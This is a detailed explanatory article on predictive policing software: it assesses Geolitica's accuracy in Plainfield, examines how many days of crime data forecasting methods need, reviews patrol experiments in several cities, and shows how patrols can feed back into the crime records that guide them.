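The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) examined the commercial product itself, by then called Geolitica, using its forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, from February to December 2018. The Markup had forecasts for 38 places, but only Plainfield provided enough data on where officers had been. Its police said they had never used the software to direct patrols, so the analysis was close to an unplanned silent test, in which forecasts are made but not acted on.

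The software produced 80 forecasts a day, each for one type of crime in one box during a shift of just under 12 hours. The reporters left out the 129 forecasts whose boxes an officer had visited, leaving 23,631. They counted a forecast as correct if someone reported that type of crime in the box during the shift. To allow for imprecise addresses, they enlarged the boxes from 500 to 600 feet on each side, which made forecasts more likely to count as correct.

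The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that fewer than 100 of the software's forecasts, or under half a percent, were correct. The success rate was 0.6 percent for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1 percent for burglary.

This success rate is the share of forecasts that came true, which statisticians call precision, and is different from a hit rate. It will be low whenever there are many boxes and few crimes. Plainfield had only 336 reported crimes of the forecast types in the whole period, so if each crime could match only one forecast, even a perfect system would have had a success rate of 1.4 percent. The Los Angeles trial did not do much better on this measure. In Southwest, 46 crimes happened in the model's 4,680 boxes, so at most about 1 percent of those forecasts were correct.

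In Plainfield, 34 of the 336 crimes matched a forecast, a hit rate of 10 percent. Whether that is high depends on how much of the city the boxes covered. Plainfield is about 15.6 square kilometres, and at any given time it had about 16 boxes for burglary and nine for robbery and aggravated assault. The rough comparison below assumes that boxes of the same type did not overlap.

| Type of crime | Area in active boxes | Crimes that matched | Hit rate | Approximate PAI |
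|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 3.4% | 8 of 116 | 7% | 2 |
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 2.0% | 20 of 139 | 14% | 7 |

The Markup concludes that the software was slightly better than throwing darts at a map. That description is about right for burglary, the crime the model was originally built around, but too harsh for robbery and assault. Random guessing is easy to beat, though, and the reporters did not test a year-long crime count or any other hot-spot map on the same crimes. The Plainfield results therefore can't show whether Geolitica forecast more crime than a simpler method would have.

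Mohler and Porter warn that low precision may cause officers to lose faith in forecasts, because they keep finding nothing in the boxes. The police department in Elgin, Illinois, was another former customer. Its chief, Ana Lalley, wrote in 2019 that officers routinely questioned the forecasts and that many thought their own experience led them to similar predictions. When the department raised this, the company warned that its software "may not be particularly effective in communities that have little crime". The criminologist David Weisburd, who had reviewed a 2011 paper by two of the company's founders, told The Markup that forecasting crime where none occurs is destructive, because bad things can happen wherever police are sent.

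The Plainfield results are a poor guide to SoundThinking's current software. The company told The Markup that it had not bought any of Geolitica's crime prediction technology or source code.

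## How many days of data each method needs

With a short data window, most cells have so few crimes that chance largely decides their ranking. A longer window reduces this noise, but it still includes crimes from before a street changed.

### Noise and staleness

Suppose cell A has two burglaries a month on average and cell B has one, and each burglary occurs independently of the others. The monthly counts then follow a Poisson distribution, in which a cell with an average of *m* crimes has exactly *k* with probability

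$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-m}\,m^k}{k!}$$

A has no burglaries in 13.5 percent of months, and B has at least one in 63 percent, so both happen in the same month about 9 percent of the time. The other combinations in which B has more burglaries than A bring the total to 18 percent.

| Data window | Expected crimes in A and B | B leads | A and B tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 and 1 | 18% | 21% |
| 3 months | 6 and 3 | 12% | 8% |
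| 6 months | 12 and 6 | 6% | 3% |
| 12 months | 24 and 12 | 2% | 1% |

A one-month map fails to rank A first almost 40 percent of the time, and a one-year map about 3 percent of the time. Identifying a busy cell is harder on a real map, because there are hundreds of quiet cells to rank it against. Among 1,000 cells that average one burglary every ten months, about five will have two or more in a given month, which equals or exceeds A's average.

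Suppose the two cells swap rates overnight, perhaps because the council gates an alley behind A and the burglars move to B. With a window of *W* months, the cells' expected counts become equal *W*/2 months after the swap. A will therefore usually stay ahead for six months on a one-year map, and for about two weeks on a one-month map.

If rates drift gradually instead, we can calculate a compromise. Let *r* be a cell's average number of crimes a month and *s* the typical proportional change in its rate over a month. The average over a window of *W* months has an error variance of *r*/*W* from chance and *s*²*r*²*W*/3 from drift. Their sum is smallest when

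$$W = \sqrt{\frac{3}{r\,s^2}}$$

With a typical drift of 10 percent a month, the best window is about 12 months for a cell with two crimes a month, six months for one with eight, and four and a half years for one with a crime every ten months. A crime that is four times as common needs a window half as long. These figures are only rough because nobody knows *s* in advance and the formula treats each cell separately.

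KDE reduces noise by drawing on crimes in neighbouring cells. It can therefore work with a shorter window than a plain count, but it blurs differences between streets. Larger cells have the same effect. Mohler and colleagues note that the best cell size generally shrinks as the amount of data grows.

### The London study of ten data periods

Chainey, Tompson and Uhlig (2008), in *The Utility of Hotspot Mapping for Predicting Spatial Patterns of Crime*, introduced the PAI and used it to compare common mapping methods. They used records of 52,844 crimes from 2002 and 2003 in the neighbouring London boroughs of Camden and Islington. They made maps from the past 1, 2 and 3 days, 1 and 2 weeks, and 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12 months, and scored each map over later periods of the same ten lengths. They did this for 1 January 2003 and repeated it for 13 March, an ordinary Thursday in term time, in case the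 weeks around Christmas were unusual.

| Crime type | All methods, January | All methods, March | KDE, January | KDE, March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residential burglary | 1.56 | 1.59 | 2.31 | 2.33 |
| Street crime | 3.24 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 4.59 |
| Theft from vehicles | 1.89 | 2.56 | 2.29 | 3.66 |
| Theft of vehicles | 1.53 | 2.14 | 2.32 | 3.05 |

(Average PAI. Street crime means robbery and theft from the person.)

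KDE did best for every crime type, and street crime was the easiest to forecast. Chainey and colleagues suggest that street crime was easiest because it clusters around shops, bars and markets, which don't move, while drivers in these boroughs park wherever they find a space. If so, old records of street crime should stay useful for longer than old records of car crime, but the study did not test this.

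The published averages combine all ten data windows, so they don't show whether a year of data worked better than a week. The smoothing bandwidth also changed with the window, because the researchers used the software's default, which depends on how widely the crimes are spread. For the January burglary maps, it was 245 metres with a year of data and 190 metres with one day. For street crime, it fell from 245 metres to 10. Separate results for each window would therefore still have mixed the effects of more data and more smoothing.

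One example uses a fixed window of three months. The 3 percent of the area marked as hot on these maps contained 8 percent of the next month's burglaries and 20 percent of its street crimes. The PAIs, 2.77 for burglary and 6.59 for street crime, were higher than the averages for KDE. Chainey and colleagues saw this as a sign that the data period may matter. But the main tests counted the highest of five shading classes as hot, which probably covered a larger area and so lowered the PAI.

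### Later tests of window length

*Predictive Hotspot Mapping for Data-driven Crime Prediction* (Sriram, Sinha and Choudhary, 2026) provides a more direct comparison, using about 46,000 calls to the police in Delhi about snatching and robbery. It forecasts 25 consecutive weeks from October 2020, with separate KDE maps for six parts of the day. The table gives the share of calls that came from the top 20 percent of the city.

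| Time of day | 1 week of data | 52 weeks of data |
|---|---|---|
| Midnight to 4 am | 50% | 68% |
| 4 am to 8 am | 56% | 72% |
| 8 am to noon | 55% | 71% |
| Noon to 4 pm | 56% | 69% |
| 4 pm to 8 pm | 58% | 72% |
| 8 pm to midnight | 61% | 75% |

A year of data performed better than a week of data at every time of day, but a week was a weak comparison because it contained so few calls. Delhi had 500 to 600 of these calls a week, so a one-week map for one part of the day used roughly 90 calls to rank 36,263 squares. The researchers did not test one or three months of data. A fifth of Delhi is also far more than police could patrol closely.

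The 52-week maps also gave each past week its own weight, without assuming that newer weeks count more. The researchers plotted the weights for two of the weeks. These ranged from about 0.01 to 0.03, compared with 0.019 if all weeks counted equally, and which of the two was larger changed over time. Each fit had only about ten calls per weight, so chance could explain much of this variation.

Sriram and colleagues also measured how quickly a map goes out of date by leaving out the most recent weeks of data. The maps were most accurate with the latest data, and skipping up to eight weekly updates reduced accuracy less than skipping more.

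In *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020) used two years of Pittsburgh's records to choose the data window and tune ten forecasting methods, then made weekly forecasts of serious violent crime for the next three years. Within the area police could realistically patrol, up to 3 percent of the city, the most accurate method was a simple count of crimes in each cell over the past 12 months. Most of the other methods were nearly as accurate, but the self-exciting model did relatively poorly.

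The trials in Los Angeles and Kent did not include this comparison with a year-long count. The result is evidence against using the self-exciting model for weekly forecasts of violent crime, although its boosts might help more with burglary and single-shift forecasts. The model tested was also closer to the 2011 version than to the simpler 2015 formula.

Pittsburgh's hot spots were stable enough for old data to stay useful. Even the neural network, whose top cells varied more than any other method's, made 44 percent of its selections in places that were hot spots for more than three-quarters of the period.

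More than a year of data may add little. In *Dynamics of crime activities in the network of city community areas*, one-month-ahead forecasts using 12 months of history explained 96.0 percent of the variation in crime between areas, and those using 24 months explained 96.8 percent. The lowest figure was 38 percent, and adding census data raised it to 94 percent. Much of the benefit of a longer history therefore probably came from learning which areas always have more crime. These areas were much larger than patrol cells, which need more history because each has fewer crimes.

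A neural network has already learned general patterns from its training data, so the recent days it uses as input for each forecast are a different kind of window. *Spatial-Temporal Meta-path Guided Explainable Crime Prediction* (2022) tested different window lengths for New York and found that 21 days gave the best overall score, though it was only slightly better than the score with one day.

One year of data is a reasonable default, but for most crimes it rests more on convention than on tests against other periods. *Deep Learning for Crime Forecasting* (2025) reports that many forecasting studies use one year of data, some use five, and a few use eight or more. The Home Office's knife crime map also covers one year. Chainey and colleagues relay a rule of thumb for cell size but none for how many days of data to use.

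### What the self-exciting model needs

In the self-exciting model, θ sets the size of the boost and the mean delay sets its length. All cells share these two values, so the software can estimate them from pairs of crimes across the whole area, but it has to estimate each cell's background rate from that cell's crimes alone.

Suppose θ is 0.2 and the mean delay is seven days in the Southwest division of Los Angeles, which had about eight relevant crimes a day. A year of data would then include about 580 triggered crimes, and 30 days about 48. Even if the software identified every triggered crime correctly, chance would typically shift the estimate of θ by about 0.03 with a month of data and by less than 0.01 with a year. The real errors would be larger because the software has to infer which crimes were triggered.

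A short window also leaves out some of the links between crimes. If a crime on the 3rd of the month triggered another on the 8th, a window that starts on the 5th contains the second crime but not its cause. With a mean delay of seven days, a 30-day window would cut off about 23 percent of triggered crimes from the crimes that caused them, and the estimate of θ would tend towards 0.15 instead of 0.2. A 365-day window would cut off only about 2 percent.

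The hardest part is telling a boost from a high background rate. Two burglaries three days apart in a one-month record could indicate either. A boost is more likely if the cell had no other burglaries in the previous eleven months, and a high background rate is more likely if it had one every fortnight. In a 30-day window, at least 1,260 of Southwest's 1,500 cells would have no crimes, and the model would estimate their risk as zero.

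But a longer record can also make the boost look too large, because it leaves more time for the slow shifts between neighbourhoods that Ornstein and Hammond warn about. Mohler and colleagues used the same 365 days, a length they call subjective, to estimate both the backgrounds and the boost. The formula does not require the same period for both, so a police force could estimate θ and the mean delay from several years of data, allowing for slow change, and the backgrounds from only the most recent year.

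### Rare crimes

Pittsburgh had 37 non-domestic homicides during the year in which Fitzpatrick and colleagues tested patrols. The city has about 7,200 cells, so the average cell would have one such homicide every 195 years. Even a cell with twenty times the average risk would usually go years without one, so no practical data window is long enough to rank cells by homicide alone.

The researchers instead forecast homicide together with rape, robbery and aggravated assault. There were 1,461 of these crimes in the year, an average of about one per cell every five years. That is enough to make a map, but robbery and assault made up 94 percent of the total and homicide only 2.5 percent. The map is useful for preventing homicide only if homicides happen in much the same places as robberies and assaults.

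A police force can also use larger areas or a longer window. Each choice makes the forecast less specific about the place, the crime or the time. Rare crimes are an even bigger problem for the self-exciting model, because 37 homicides produce very few close pairs for estimating a boost.

The number of days needed also depends on the type of record. In Delhi, fewer than 15 percent of calls about street crime become formal complaints, so one month of calls contains at least as many events as six months of complaints. But the calls needed more cleaning. Sriram and colleagues removed 21 percent of their initial 65,057 records as duplicates. On a one-week map, two calls about the same robbery could be enough to make a square with little crime look like a hot spot.

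### Late reports and uncertain times

Sriram and colleagues note that victims of street crime call the police almost immediately, while victims of burglary often report it much later. If burglaries took three days on average to enter the records, with delays that followed an exponential distribution, a seven-day map would miss about 39 percent of the burglaries committed in its window, a 30-day map about 10 percent and a one-year map less than 1 percent.

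Reporting delays mainly add noise if they are similar everywhere. If they are longer in some places, such as streets with many second homes, a short-window map will also rank those places too low. In a self-exciting model with a mean gap of seven days between linked crimes, a burglary recorded three days late has already lost 35 percent of its boost to predicted risk.

Even after a crime is reported, the time it occurred may be uncertain. Ratcliffe (2002), in *Aoristic Signatures and the Spatio-Temporal Analysis of High Volume Crime Patterns*, notes that the times in police databases often reflect the victim's routine, such as when someone left for work and came home. His aoristic method uses the earliest and latest possible times to calculate how likely the crime is to have occurred at any given time.

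An analyst can apply the same idea to a data window. If a burglary happened sometime in the past two weeks, a seven-day map should count it as half a burglary, because only half of that period falls inside the window. With a one-year window, this affects only the few crimes whose possible period crosses its start.

Some crime records have no usable time or place, including about 11 percent of those in the Baltimore County data that Porter and Reich used. A longer window makes up for the smaller number of records, but it can't correct the map if the missing records come mostly from certain places.

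### Seasons and sudden changes

A one-year window includes each season once, so it never overcounts summer or winter. But in July it gives last January's crimes the same weight as June's. A three-month window follows the seasons with a delay. If crime moves to the seafront every summer, a map made on 1 June from the previous three months mostly shows the spring pattern. Adding data from the same weeks in earlier years can help.

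A short window can also fall in an unusual period. Chainey and colleagues' one-week map for 1 January used only crimes from 25 to 31 December. For both kinds of car crime, the average PAI was clearly lower in January than in March. Christmas could explain this, but two dates are too few to tell. A 30-day window also includes two days of the week five times and the others four times, so 28 days is a slightly better choice.

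The 2020 lockdowns were a harder case because they changed both the amount of crime and its mix. Research that Moews reviews found that the fall in crime came mainly from minor offences committed in groups, while homicide and domestic violence stayed level or rose. An analyst might therefore have needed to drop pre-lockdown theft records but could have kept the homicide records.

Sriram and colleagues forecast crime in Delhi from a year of past data that included the city's lockdown, and they report that their model coped well. One likely reason is that the model turns each week's calls into a separate map before combining them, so a week with few calls doesn't count for less. The forecasts also began in October 2020, months after the lockdown started, so they show that a model can work with a lockdown in its data, but not how well it would have forecast crime in the lockdown's first weeks.

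### Choosing a window by testing

An analyst can test several windows on the force's own records:

1. Decide on the crime type, the length of the forecast and the number of cells that officers can patrol.
2. Go back through past weeks. For each one, draw a map with each candidate window, such as 1, 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, using only the reports that were already in the database when that week began.
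3. Mark the same number of cells on every map and count the week's crimes inside them.
4. Choose the window with the most hits, then check it on later weeks that played no part in the choice.

The second step requires the date on which each report entered the system. Without it, the test would include late reports the analyst could not have had at the time, which would make short windows look better than they are. The last step is necessary because the best score among five windows will be partly due to luck. Fitzpatrick and colleagues kept three of their five years for this check. In the Portland contest, *Scalable high-resolution forecasting of sparse spatiotemporal events with kernel methods* used validation periods from five years, so one unusual season was less likely to determine the settings.

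The same test works for the self-exciting model if the analyst refits the model for each week and window. For KDE, the analyst should also try several bandwidths with each window, because a month of data may need more smoothing than a year of data.

A small force may not get a clear answer. Suppose it has 30 relevant crimes a week and about 5 percent of them, or 78 a year, fall in the areas its maps mark. Over that year, 30 crimes fall in areas marked only by the 12-month map, and 18 in areas marked only by the 3-month map. If the two windows were equally accurate, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine. The force could test more years, or treat the two as equally accurate and choose based on how often it wants patrols to move.

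## How often patrols move and what that does to crime

A daily patrol map includes a fixed number of cells, so two cells with almost the same score can get very different amounts of patrol. Suppose the map includes twenty cells, and the software predicts 0.0200 crimes a day in the twentieth-ranked cell and 0.0198 in the twenty-first, a difference of one crime in about fourteen years. In the Los Angeles trial, a cell on the map got an average of 31 minutes of patrol a day, while the cell just below the cut-off got no directed patrol. If the two cells swap places overnight, officers go to a different street even though the risk has barely changed.

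The number of swaps depends on how closely the scores bunch around the cut-off and how much they change each day. On a seven-day map, dozens of cells have exactly one crime, and a single new report can push any of them off. On a one-year map, one more burglary adds perhaps a tenth to a busy cell's total.

### How long cells stay on the map

Mohler and colleagues took the twenty boxes for one shift in the Southwest division and counted how many appeared again for the same shift on later days.

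| Time since the first map | Model's boxes that appeared again | Analyst's boxes that appeared again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 97% | 27% |
| 30 days | 62% | 3% |

The model replaced fewer than one of its twenty boxes a day, and about twelve were still on the map a month later. If it had permanently dropped 3 percent of its boxes each day, only about eight would have remained after 30 days, so either some boxes hardly ever left the map or some that left came back. The analyst replaced about fifteen boxes from one map to the next. The overlap rose again between maps around seven days apart, which suggests that the analyst chose some places by day of the week. Maps a month apart overlapped only slightly more than the 1 percent or so that random choice would give.

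The model moved patrols less mainly because of its background rate, even though its formula gives extra weight to recent crimes. A map that uses 365 days of crimes shares 335 of those days with the map from a month earlier, while a seven-day map shares none.

The boost in Southwest probably didn't move the boxes around much. On the 117 days when officers did not have the model's map, its twenty boxes had 46 crimes, or about 0.02 per box per day. With a θ of 0.2 and a mean delay of seven days, as in the earlier examples, a new burglary would add almost 0.03 a day to its cell's score, which would probably be enough to put even a quiet cell on the map. Southwest had about eight crimes a day, nearly all of them outside the boxes, so with those values several boxes would have changed every day. The fitted boost was therefore probably much smaller than in those examples, or spread over a much longer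 time. Either way, the model chose cells much as a yearly count would.

The analyst's boxes changed even faster than they would have under a simple seven-day count, which loses only a seventh of its data each day. Mohler and colleagues think the analyst gave the previous night's crimes the most weight. The analyst could also pick quite different boxes on two similar days, because there were more than fifty crimes from the past week to choose from.

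Fitzpatrick and colleagues found similar stability in their weekly forecasts for Pittsburgh, where each method chose the top 1 percent of the city, or about 72 cells. They used an entropy index to measure how widely each method spread its choices. The index converts into the number of cells a method would have used if it had chosen them all equally often. This number was about 81 for the self-exciting model, 83 for a 12-month count, 114 for KDE and 343 for a neural network.

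### Crime on model days and analyst days

Mohler and colleagues estimate that patrols on model days reduced burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles by 7.4 percent, and they find no significant effect on analyst days. Both results come from a regression of daily crime on patrol time:

$$Y_{ij} = \mu_j + \beta_k X_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *Y<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of crimes in the whole of division *j* on day *i*, and *X<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of minutes officers spent in the boxes. μ<sub>j</sub> is the expected number of crimes with no directed patrol, which is different from a cell's background rate. β<sub>k</sub> is the change in crime for each extra minute, with separate values for model days and analyst days. ε<sub>ij</sub> is the part of each day's crime that the regression doesn't explain.

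| Map that officers had | Change in crimes per 1,000 minutes of patrol | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model's | −0.98 | −1.82 to −0.14 |
| Analyst's | −0.47 | −1.47 to +0.54 |

Officers spent a little over 600 minutes a day in the model's boxes. At that level, the regression implies 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division than the 58.2 expected with no directed patrol. The 7.4 percent reduction is therefore the estimated difference in crime between average directed patrol and none. CrimeSolutions, the US Department of Justice's database of evaluated programmes, instead presents it as a significant reduction compared with the analysts' patrols.

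The paper does not test whether the two effects differ. Only one is statistically significant, but the confidence interval for analyst days includes the estimate for model days. The effects differ by 0.51 crimes per 1,000 minutes. Based on the paper's standard errors, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 44 percent of the time.

A more serious problem is that patrol time was not random. The researchers chose each day's map at random, but officers visited the boxes when they had time between calls. On days with less crime, officers get fewer calls and can spend longer in the boxes. The regression would then link more patrol with less crime even if the patrols prevented no crime. Mohler and colleagues suggest that new calls determined how long officers stayed in a box. Patrol time also rose during the trial in Foothill and Southwest, and the regression has no term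 for the date, so a seasonal fall in crime could look like an effect of patrol.

The estimate also looks too large to come from the boxes alone. In Southwest, the 46 crimes in the model's boxes on analyst days come to fewer than three a week, so patrols could not have prevented 4.3 a week there. On the 117 days when officers had the model's map, the same number of boxes had 38 crimes. That is about one fewer crime every two weeks, and a difference of eight could easily be chance. Most of the estimated effect would have to come from streets outside the boxes. This is possible because, as the researchers suggest, a burglar who sees a patrol car may stay home for the evening. But the link between quiet days and longer patrols could also explain the result.

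Comparing total crime on the two kinds of day avoids this problem, because the researchers did choose the days at random.

| Division | Crimes per day, model's map | Crimes per day, analyst's map |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 5.58 (62 days) | 5.60 (62 days) |
| North Hollywood | 8.73 (70 days) | 8.93 (82 days) |
| Southwest | 8.38 (117 days) | 8.43 (117 days) |

Model days had about 1 percent less crime after adjusting for the mix of divisions. If crimes occur independently, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 percent less to 5 percent more.

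The regression gives a different impression because it estimates more crime with no patrol on model days than on analyst days in all three divisions. In Southwest, the estimates are 9.12 and 8.79 crimes a day. A map that no officer follows can't affect crime, so this difference is probably due to chance or a fault in the regression. The difference cancels out most of the larger estimated effect of patrol on model days.

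The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. The regression's estimates of the effect of patrol under each map imply about 4 percent less crime with the model's map than with the analyst's, at each map's average patrol time. The trial would have needed roughly 2,500 days instead of 510 to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small. Any deterrence that lasted overnight would also have reduced crime the next day, whichever map officers had then. Mohler and colleagues cite evidence that a patrol's effect lasts only about two hours, so this probably made little difference.

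*Micro Places*, part of an evidence database from CEBCP, a research centre at George Mason University, rates the trial "very rigorous" and the approach "effective". The random choice of maps supports the rating for rigour, but the "effective" rating depends on the regression, whose key variable was not randomly assigned.

### Experiments in Shreveport and Philadelphia

Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, compared forecasts with conventional crime maps for 29 weeks in 2012, and the research organisation RAND evaluated the trial. Three districts used the forecasts, and three others sent extra patrols to recent clusters of crime. The police department grouped districts with similar crime levels and assigned them at random within each group. Officers in all six districts worked the extra patrols on overtime.

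The Shreveport model used logistic regression, rather than a self-exciting process, to estimate the chance of a property crime over the next month in each cell, about 120 metres across. Its inputs included crimes from the past six months, the past 14 days and the same month a year earlier, as well as juvenile arrests and calls about disorder. Crimes from the past 14 days therefore counted twice, which gave them extra weight.

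The department planned to run the model every week but switched to once a month almost immediately, because the hot spots barely changed. Officers in one command who received new maps said they already knew where the hot spots were. From the third month, analysts updated the maps each day with the latest crimes, suspicious activity and police stops, which helped commanders choose which hot spots to visit. The forecasts stayed the same all month, so people decided any daily changes in where patrols went.

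Compared with the same seven months of 2011, average property crime per district fell from 357 to 318 where police used the forecasts and from 324 to 300 where they used conventional maps. The fall was 16 crimes larger in the forecast districts, but the standard error was 54, and RAND found no statistical evidence that the forecasts reduced crime more than the maps did. With so few districts, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a reduction only if it was about 30 percent or more.

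The forecast districts also didn't carry out the same programme. Their commanders never held the planned monthly meetings to agree on tactics, and overtime fell by almost two-thirds between August and September. In two districts under one commander, crime fell by about 35 percent relative to the comparison districts in the first four months, but this reversed in November and December. RAND warns against reading much into the early drop, because gaps that large had appeared in earlier years without an experiment.

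The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* contrasts the Los Angeles and Shreveport experiments and concludes that more rigorous tests have had more modest results. But CEBCP rates the Shreveport experiment as less rigorous than the Los Angeles one. Neither experiment was likely to detect a benefit of a few percent, so the null result in Shreveport doesn't show that the forecasts were useless.

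In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) studied what officers should do with a forecast. HunchLab, PredPol's former rival, chose three cells about 150 metres across in each police district for an eight-hour shift. The researchers randomly assigned twenty districts to four groups of five. In the first group, officers heard about the cells at roll call. The second group also had a marked car that patrolled the cells, and the third had an unmarked car instead. The fourth had no access to the forecasts. The experiment covered property crime for three months in 2015. The researchers then randomly reassigned the districts and covered violent crime for three months that winter.

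Where marked cars patrolled, expected property crimes were 31 percent lower than in the districts without forecasts, but this estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 73 percent lower to 78 percent higher. The comparison districts had only 68 property crimes in the relevant areas in three months, so a 31 percent reduction would be about 20 crimes across five districts. Property crime was slightly higher with unmarked cars and with roll-call briefings alone, but neither difference was significant. The violent crime results were even less informative, because the comparison districts had only 24 violent crimes in those areas.

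HunchLab also made small random changes to its choice of cells so that it was less likely to pick the same ones several days in a row. Its developers had learned from another city that officers got bored with returning to the same place. Some of the movement was therefore unrelated to changes in crime risk, and this randomness made the forecasts less accurate.

During 101 ride-alongs, observers saw that officers couldn't realistically stay inside areas little bigger than a city block, especially where many streets were one-way. The researchers therefore also counted crimes in the surrounding cells. If a patrol covers the neighbouring streets anyway, it matters less which of two adjoining cells is marked on the map.

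All the Philadelphia patrols used the same forecasting software, and none followed a map of long-standing hot spots. The experiment therefore compared types of patrol and did not test whether forecasts work better than an ordinary hot-spot map.

### Fixed and moving patrols

Most studies of hot-spot policing keep patrols at a fixed set of places, so the evidence that it works mainly supports keeping patrols in the same places. Ratcliffe and colleagues cite a 2012 systematic review by the Campbell Collaboration, which found that 80 percent of hot-spot interventions reported noteworthy reductions in crime and disorder. This percentage does not show how much crime the interventions prevented or how much patrol they required.

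Some successful programmes were very intensive. In the earlier Philadelphia foot patrol experiment, officers patrolled the same areas for 16 hours a day, five days a week, and crime was 23 percent lower than in comparison areas. In Dayton, Ohio, two hours of foot patrol per shift did not significantly reduce violent crime. The Los Angeles boxes received half an hour a day, much less than either, so the results from fixed hot spots may not carry over to daily forecasts, even if the locations are equally good.

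The number of crimes a patrol prevents depends on how many would otherwise happen in the area it covers and what share of them it stops. Moving the patrol is worthwhile only if the new area has more crime or if the patrol would prevent a larger share of it there.

The closest comparison is Fitzpatrick and colleagues' study of a year of patrols in Pittsburgh, which began in November 2017. Each week they selected two kinds of hot spot. Chronic hot spots were the cells with the highest number of serious violent crimes over the past 12 months, and temporary hot spots were the cells where a neural network predicted the largest rise above the yearly average. They divided each of the city's six police zones in half and alternated which half got the extra patrols. Selected cells in the other half served as controls. Officers spent an average of about 35 minutes a day at each hot spot, whether chronic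 or temporary.

| Type of hot spot | Violent crimes without extra patrols | Violent crimes with extra patrols | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic | 80 | 61 | 24% |
| Temporary | 15 | 10 | 33% |

The percentage reduction was larger at temporary hot spots, but the counts there are so small that the difference could easily be chance. More importantly, the temporary hot spots had less crime to prevent. Even if patrols had stopped all 15 crimes there, they would have prevented fewer than the 19 they prevented at the chronic hot spots.

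The evidence that patrols reduced crime is weaker than the researchers report. They found a highly significant effect for the two types combined, but their regression assumes that crime counts vary as much in quiet cells as in hot spots, which makes the estimates for hot spots look too precise. In a simple comparison of totals, there were 95 crimes without the extra patrols and 71 with them, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in sixteen. The researchers also found reductions from foot patrols but not from car patrols, although officers chose when to walk. If that result is right, how officers patrol may matter more than how often their map changes.

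The Pittsburgh patrols moved weekly and targeted violent crime, so the experiment doesn't show how daily moves would affect burglary, where much of the near-repeat risk fades within days. The temporary model was designed to find increases above the average, and it usually left the busiest places to the chronic list. The researchers wanted to spread police protection more widely as well as prevent crime. PredPol's formula adds the recent increase to the long-term risk, so it can keep the busiest places on its map.

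None of these experiments tested daily updates against a map of long-standing hot spots that stayed fixed for months. The Los Angeles trial compared the model's fairly stable map with one that changed much faster. If the model's patrols did prevent more crime there, the more stable map did better.

By a rough calculation, daily updates might add little in a place like Southwest. If commanders printed the model's map once a month and kept using it, on an average day four or five of its twenty boxes would differ from the latest version. At the rate in the silent test, that many boxes would have two or three crimes a month. Suppose the updated boxes had twice as many, and patrols prevented a quarter of the crimes in them. Updating the map every day would then prevent less than one extra crime a month, in a division that has about 250 a month. The gain could be larger in a city where recent crimes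 raise the risk more sharply.

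## How patrols change the records that guide later patrols

Officers record some of the crimes they come across on patrol, and those records raise the score of the place they were patrolling. HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016) explains how this can become a feedback loop (HRDAG is the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit in San Francisco):

1. A map built from past records sends officers to the cells with the most recorded crime.
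2. The officers see crimes there that nobody would have reported, such as drug possession, and record them.
3. The new records raise those cells' scores, even if the amount of crime hasn't changed.
4. The next map sends officers back. Crimes in the other cells enter the records only if someone reports them.

This can happen with any method that ranks places by recorded crime, including pins on a map.

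The loop is strongest for detected crime, because the number of detected crimes depends directly on where officers go and what they look for. Isaac (2018) reports in *Human in the Loop* that after New York police began to focus on minor offences, arrests for having marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003. A hot-spot map of those arrests would mostly have shown where police were focusing their enforcement.

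A burglary victim, by contrast, will usually call the police whether or not a patrol car has passed that day. But reported crime still depends on policing to some extent. Isaac cites research by Levitt on 26 large American cities, in which having 10 percent more officers per resident was associated with a rise of about 1.5 percent in the reporting rate for household thefts. Police can also discourage reports. Desmond and colleagues, whom Isaac also cites, estimate that minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after officers there beat a man named Frank Jude.

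### A two-area example

Suppose two areas each have 10 crimes a day, and victims and witnesses report 40 percent of them. Police have one patrol, which detects half the crimes in the area it covers. Semsar and colleagues use the same two percentages in their Baltimore simulation. In the patrolled area, the public reports 4 crimes a day and officers detect half of the other 6, so the police record 7, compared with 4 in the other area.

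Before the patrol began, each area had 4 recorded crimes a day. The table shows how the patrolled area's share of the total score grows under three methods. The self-exciting model has a θ of 0.2 and a mean delay of seven days, and its background rate comes from the past year.

| Time since the patrol began | 30-day window | 365-day window | Self-exciting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 54.0% | 50.4% | 52.5% |
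| 30 days | 63.6% | 51.5% | 54.5% |
| 6 months | 63.6% | 57.9% | 59.2% |
| 1 year | 63.6% | 63.6% | 63.6% |

The two windows and the self-exciting model all end at 7 out of 11, or about 64 percent. The detection gap (7 recorded crimes against 4) sets that endpoint, while the length of the window determines how quickly the records become distorted. The self-exciting model distorts them faster than one window and slower than the other because it combines a year-long background with boosts that respond within days.

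If the patrol always goes to the area with more recorded crime, it will stay where it is even if the other area becomes much more dangerous. The other area would need more than 17.5 crimes a day for its reports to exceed the 7 crimes recorded daily in the patrolled area. Suppose the patrol has been there for a year when crime in the other area jumps to 20 a day, producing 8 reports. A 30-day map would move the patrol about 23 days after the jump, and a 365-day map would move it after about nine months. Using a shorter window therefore corrects a mistake sooner, although it also distorts the records sooner.

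If the map used only detected crimes, it would show 5 a day in the patrolled area and none in the other. The patrol would then stay where it was however much crime rose in the other area, because reported crimes provide the only information about places where officers don't go.

The example probably exaggerates the loop for burglary. A patrol that spends half an hour a day in a cell, as in Los Angeles, probably detects far fewer than half of the burglaries there. If it detected 5 percent, the patrolled area would have 4.3 recorded burglaries a day instead of 7, and its share would level off at 52 percent.

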